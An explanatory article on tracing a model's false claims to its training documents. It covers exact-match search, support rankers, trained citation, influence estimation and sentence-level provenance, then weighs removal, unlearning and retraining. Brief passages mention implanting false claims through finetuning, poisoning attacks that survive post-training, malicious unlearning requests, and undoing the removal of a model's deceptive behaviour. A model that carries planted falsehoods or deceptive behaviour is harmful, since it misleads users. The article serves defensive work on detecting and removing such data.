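Source labels, records and signatures have to be in place before training, but often nobody notices a forgery until a finished model repeats it. Suppose a model with web search switched off tells a user that bixonimania is a form of dark circles linked to blue light. Its weights contain no reference to the *Cureus* article or the preprints, so the developer has to reconstruct the connection between the claim and those documents.

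A document supports a claim if it states or implies that claim, and it caused the claim if the model would have been less likely to make it without that document. The documents that support a claim are often different from the ones that caused it. For example, the *Cureus* article supports the claim about bixonimania even if the model learned that claim entirely from a blog post.

### Searching for the same words

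DFRLab started from a known RT article and tested whether a model could recite it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, starts from a model's answer and looks for training documents that contain the same wording. It searches everything that the institute's OLMo 2 32B model trained on, 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

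The speed comes from an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, and about 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion entries. If the phrase is missing, the entry just before or just after its place in the list shares the longest opening with it. One lookup for each position in the model's answer therefore finds the longest match starting at that position.

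Most matches are stock phrases. To filter them out, OLMoTrace gives each matching phrase a score

p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) is the share of the training data that token t makes up. Long phrases with unusual words score lowest, and the tool keeps only the lowest-scoring ones, 23 of them for an answer of 450 tokens. A sentence about bixonimania would probably be among them. OLMoTrace then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how many keywords they share with the question and answer. For most web pages the user can also see the original address.

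Any rewording breaks an exact match, as *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows with code whose variables were renamed. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than another method did, because each new name split the passage into short pieces that many documents share.

A match can also mislead. OLMoTrace merges overlapping phrases into one highlight, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged text may not occur anywhere in the corpus. For example, one document might contain "the company hid the lead results" and another "the lead results for years". The tool could highlight "the company hid the lead results for years", although no document contains that phrase. A later variant, SimpleTrace, merges phrases only if the combined text exists in the corpus.

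The words that match training documents are often not the ones that matter. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found 86% of the copied tokens in the intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. A small share is natural because the decision takes few words, but a user would learn little from these matches about where it came from.

Newer tools can match text despite some rewording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds while allowing for replaced, added or dropped words. This would help find lightly edited copies, but similar wording can express a different fact. The tool rates "gold medal" and "bronze medals" about 0.62 similar, where 1 is identical, so a search for a story with nineteen sampling points might well return the version with nine. *Scaling Inherently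 Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose developers compare the meaning of each part of its reply with an index of about 11 billion pieces of its training text. In principle, this method could find a text even after it had been completely rewritten.

All these methods need access to the training corpus. A company can search its own corpus, but outsiders can search only those of open models such as OLMo. For other models, they can search Common Crawl, but a page found there may not have been used in training.

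Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the model's claim or supports it. An article that quotes a false claim to debunk it will also match.

### Ranking documents by support

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested whether a program can find the document that supports an answer when the wording offers few clues. They built a benchmark, FakeWiki, from 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things. They then trained nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles, so they knew where any correct answer came from.

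Each article also has paraphrases, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which do not. An anti-document keeps the article's subject, style and much of its wording but leaves out the facts needed to answer the questions. For example, if an article gave the year an imaginary lighthouse was built, its anti-document might describe the same lighthouse without the year. A method that only detects similar topics would choose the anti-document as well as the article.

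The researchers asked five short questions about each article, in plain form and in four disguised forms. The table shows how often a correct source was among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best of eleven text-search methods | Ranker trained by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
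| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The trained ranker is a small neural network that learns from answers with known sources to score an answer's true source higher than its anti-document. It improved the results but usually failed on indirect questions. It also chose among only thousands of documents, so a developer with billions would first need an ordinary search to produce a shortlist. To get training answers with known sources, a developer could plant invented articles, as the researchers did, but the experiment doesn't show that a ranker trained this way works on ordinary web pages.

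Paraphrases count as correct sources here, which makes sense for finding support. In a laundering case, a ranker would be marked correct for returning the local blog that repeated the "Clean Water Forum" paper, even though the investigator wants to know who wrote the paper. Li and colleagues say that a high rank doesn't prove that a document caused an answer.

### Models that name their sources

A developer could also train the model to cite its training documents from memory. The model then has to produce the source label, not just read it, so the label's position matters a lot.

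In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 synthetic documents. Each document contained facts about several invented people and had its own identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with a citation, and tested it on the other half.

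When each document had a single identifier at its beginning or end, the model answered questions but could not cite the documents in the test half. The researchers suspect that an identifier at the end teaches the model to produce it after a whole document, whereas a question usually concerns one fact. Putting the identifier after every sentence solved this but made the model worse at ordinary text. A single identifier at the end also worked if the model recited part of the document before citing it. Both methods required training on several versions of each document, with the sentences in a different order in each version.

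Tracing claims to real documents is harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses about 100,000 documents from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and the research archive arXiv, along with recently written fictional ones. It identifies documents by title and compares two methods. Passive indexing puts the title after the text. Active indexing adds practice questions, some of which name a document and ask what it says, while others ask for an answer and the titles of its sources.

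| Documents | Passive indexing, 7 billion parameters | Active indexing, 7 billion | Active indexing, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.9% |
| Common Crawl | 8.9% | 29.3% | 19.7% |
| arXiv papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | 10.5% |

The figures are the share of citations that were correct. For the last two rows, only one document counted as correct, so citing another page with the same fact was scored as an error. About seven in ten of the best model's citations were wrong. The fictional documents had the lowest score. They are the closest equivalent to forgeries, because the model could not have learned their contents anywhere else.

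The practice questions added 2.75 billion tokens to a corpus of 392 million, seven times its size. Huang and colleagues found that citations kept improving as they added more practice text, so the method may improve further. But adding seven times as much text to a corpus of trillions of tokens would be very expensive.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by teaching citation only for sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. In both studies, the software limits the model's citations to a list of real identifiers, so that it can't invent one. Under their proposal, a forged page could be left off that list, and a model that learned a false claim from it could then cite a respectable document instead.

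A citation that a model gives from memory is generated text, not a record of the model's training. A user has to open the cited document to check that it supports the claim, and even if it does, the model may have learned the claim elsewhere.

### Estimating what caused a claim

Influence estimation tries to measure cause. The influence of a document z on a claim q is the change in the model's error on q if the developer trains again without z:

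influence(z, q) = L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and θ₋z is the weights after training without z. A positive value means that the document made the claim more likely. Since nobody can retrain a large model once per document, researchers estimate the value from gradients:

influence(z, q) ∝ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the same comparison of two gradients that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to explain source tags, but it adds a correction, H⁻¹, for how sharply the error changes in different directions. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

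In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared whether a passage supports a claim with whether it influenced the model to make that claim. They used both their influence method, TrackStar, and an ordinary keyword search to search all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. To test whether a retrieved passage influenced the model, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured how much more likely the answer became.

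| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model. In one example, the model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top result was a biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a California professor, which doesn't mention Shumye. The biography may have strengthened an association between the first name and Ethiopia, from which the model could guess the city. The extra training step is an imperfect test, because a passage can affect a finished model differently from how it affected the model during the original training.

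Repeated claims are harder to trace. If twenty sites publish the same invented phone call, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has little influence by the definition above, although together they caused the model's claim. Repetition also makes estimates of influence less accurate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. When each fact appeared in only one document, a widely used method called TRAK found about 90% of the correct documents. When each fact appeared in fifty differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10%.

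Part of the problem was that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, while the methods average over all of them. The usual measure of error also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. Its gradient contains the factor (1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and this is only 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%. Removing that factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Keyword search also did well because the invented names were distinctive, and it would probably do well on "bixonimania" for the same reason.

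Influence estimates are still weak for ordinary facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They checked whether influence methods could pick out those sentences. In the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten results mentioned both parts, and most of the others mentioned only one. Checking such estimates by retraining takes a lot of computing even for research models. It took about 5,700 GPU hours for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

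A developer looking for a forgery will usually do better to start with the documents that support the claim than with those that influenced the model's answer. A forged article that states a false claim is worth removing whether or not it caused the answer, whereas a biography that made the model more likely to say Addis Ababa is not a problem.

### Can sentence-level tracing expose laundering before training?

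Tracing can also start from a document instead of a model's answer. TROVE, a benchmark by Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), tests whether a program can link each sentence of a text to the sentences it came from and classify the connection as quotation, compression (a summary or paraphrase), inference or other. If this worked on web pages, a developer could find out before training that several apparently separate reports come from a single source.

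Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the eleven language models tested, scored 51.18 out of 100 overall for finding the sentences and classifying the connections. Of the sentences it chose, 74% were correct, and it found 55% of those it should have. These scores came after a search had narrowed down the candidates; without that step, its overall score was 9.61. Current models would probably do better, since those tested date from early 2025 or before.

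Even imperfect links could be useful for laundering. Suppose a local blog took ten sentences from a trade magazine, which took them from the "Clean Water Forum" paper. If a program finds each link 55% of the time, it will trace a given sentence all the way back with a probability of 0.55², or about 30%. The chance that it traces at least one of the ten is

1 − (1 − 0.30)¹⁰ ≈ 97%

if errors are independent, which is optimistic. Since about a quarter of the links would be false, a developer should require several between the same two documents before treating one as a copy.

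TROVE supplies the candidate documents, on average between one and four for each text, but a developer would have to find them in a crawl of billions of pages, for instance by grouping pages about the same event. The benchmark contains no invented statements, so it doesn't test how often a program finds a "source" for a sentence that has none. The links also don't show which of two web pages came first, though capture dates may help.

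With all this in place, the developer could discover that the blog, the magazine and the forum amount to a single source. The chain would still end at the forum, because the agency that wrote the paper published no earlier version under its own name to link to.

### What to do after finding a bad source

The easiest step is to remove the source from the next corpus. A search for "bixonimania" would find nearly every relevant page. To find a story without a distinctive word, the developer would need the records of near-copies and a search by meaning for rewrites and translations.

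A strict view is that only retraining from scratch works for models already in use. The strongest evidence for this view is against unlearning, which means altering a model's weights to remove something it has learned. According to *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026), researchers developed unlearning methods to avoid the cost of full retraining. But *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that these methods tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it, so further training can bring it back. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), ordinary finetuning on a few dozen examples undid the removal of deceptive behaviour.

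Unlearning can still be useful despite these results. The erasure study presents a method that withstands retraining better than earlier ones. And if users can't retrain a model, suppressing a false claim may be enough to keep it out of the answers, at least until the developer next trains the model. But attackers could also exploit a removal procedure. The study of reasoning models describes how they could use malicious unlearning requests to manipulate a model's answers, and a propagandist could likewise report accurate articles as forgeries.

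Further training is a less drastic way to correct a false claim. The finetuning that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false claims should also be able to replace them with true ones, though their experiments don't show how lasting such corrections would be. Each correction may also take thousands of documents, which is feasible for a dangerous medical error but not for everything a propaganda network has published. Training on clean text that doesn't mention the false claim is less dependable, since most of Zhang and colleagues' poisoning attacks survived post-training.

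Of these options, only retraining without the bad documents keeps their text out of the weights altogether. If the documents appeared only in a late stage of training, the developer could save money by restarting from weights stored before that stage. But retraining removes a claim only if the developer has found every document the model could learn it from.

Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment shows how difficult it can be to trace a model's claim to its source documents. Their model, trained on Wikipedia, had learned about 660 of 3,221 facts (20.5%). They removed the sentences that mention both parts of each learned fact, and many that mention only one, then trained a new model. It failed on 261 of the 660 facts, about 40%, but still got the rest right. Its overall score fell by only 3.2 points because it also got some new facts right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a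 model can guess many real facts from related ones, such as a person's nationality from their name. Removing the documents about an invented disease should work better because the disease has less indirect support, but a false story that fits what a model has already learned about a war could be harder to remove.

Full retraining is therefore not always necessary. A developer who only needs to stop a harmful answer can correct or suppress the claim now and filter the documents out of the next model's corpus. A developer who has to show that a model learned nothing from a particular source does need to retrain it, but that is sufficient only if the developer's records are good enough to find every copy of the source.
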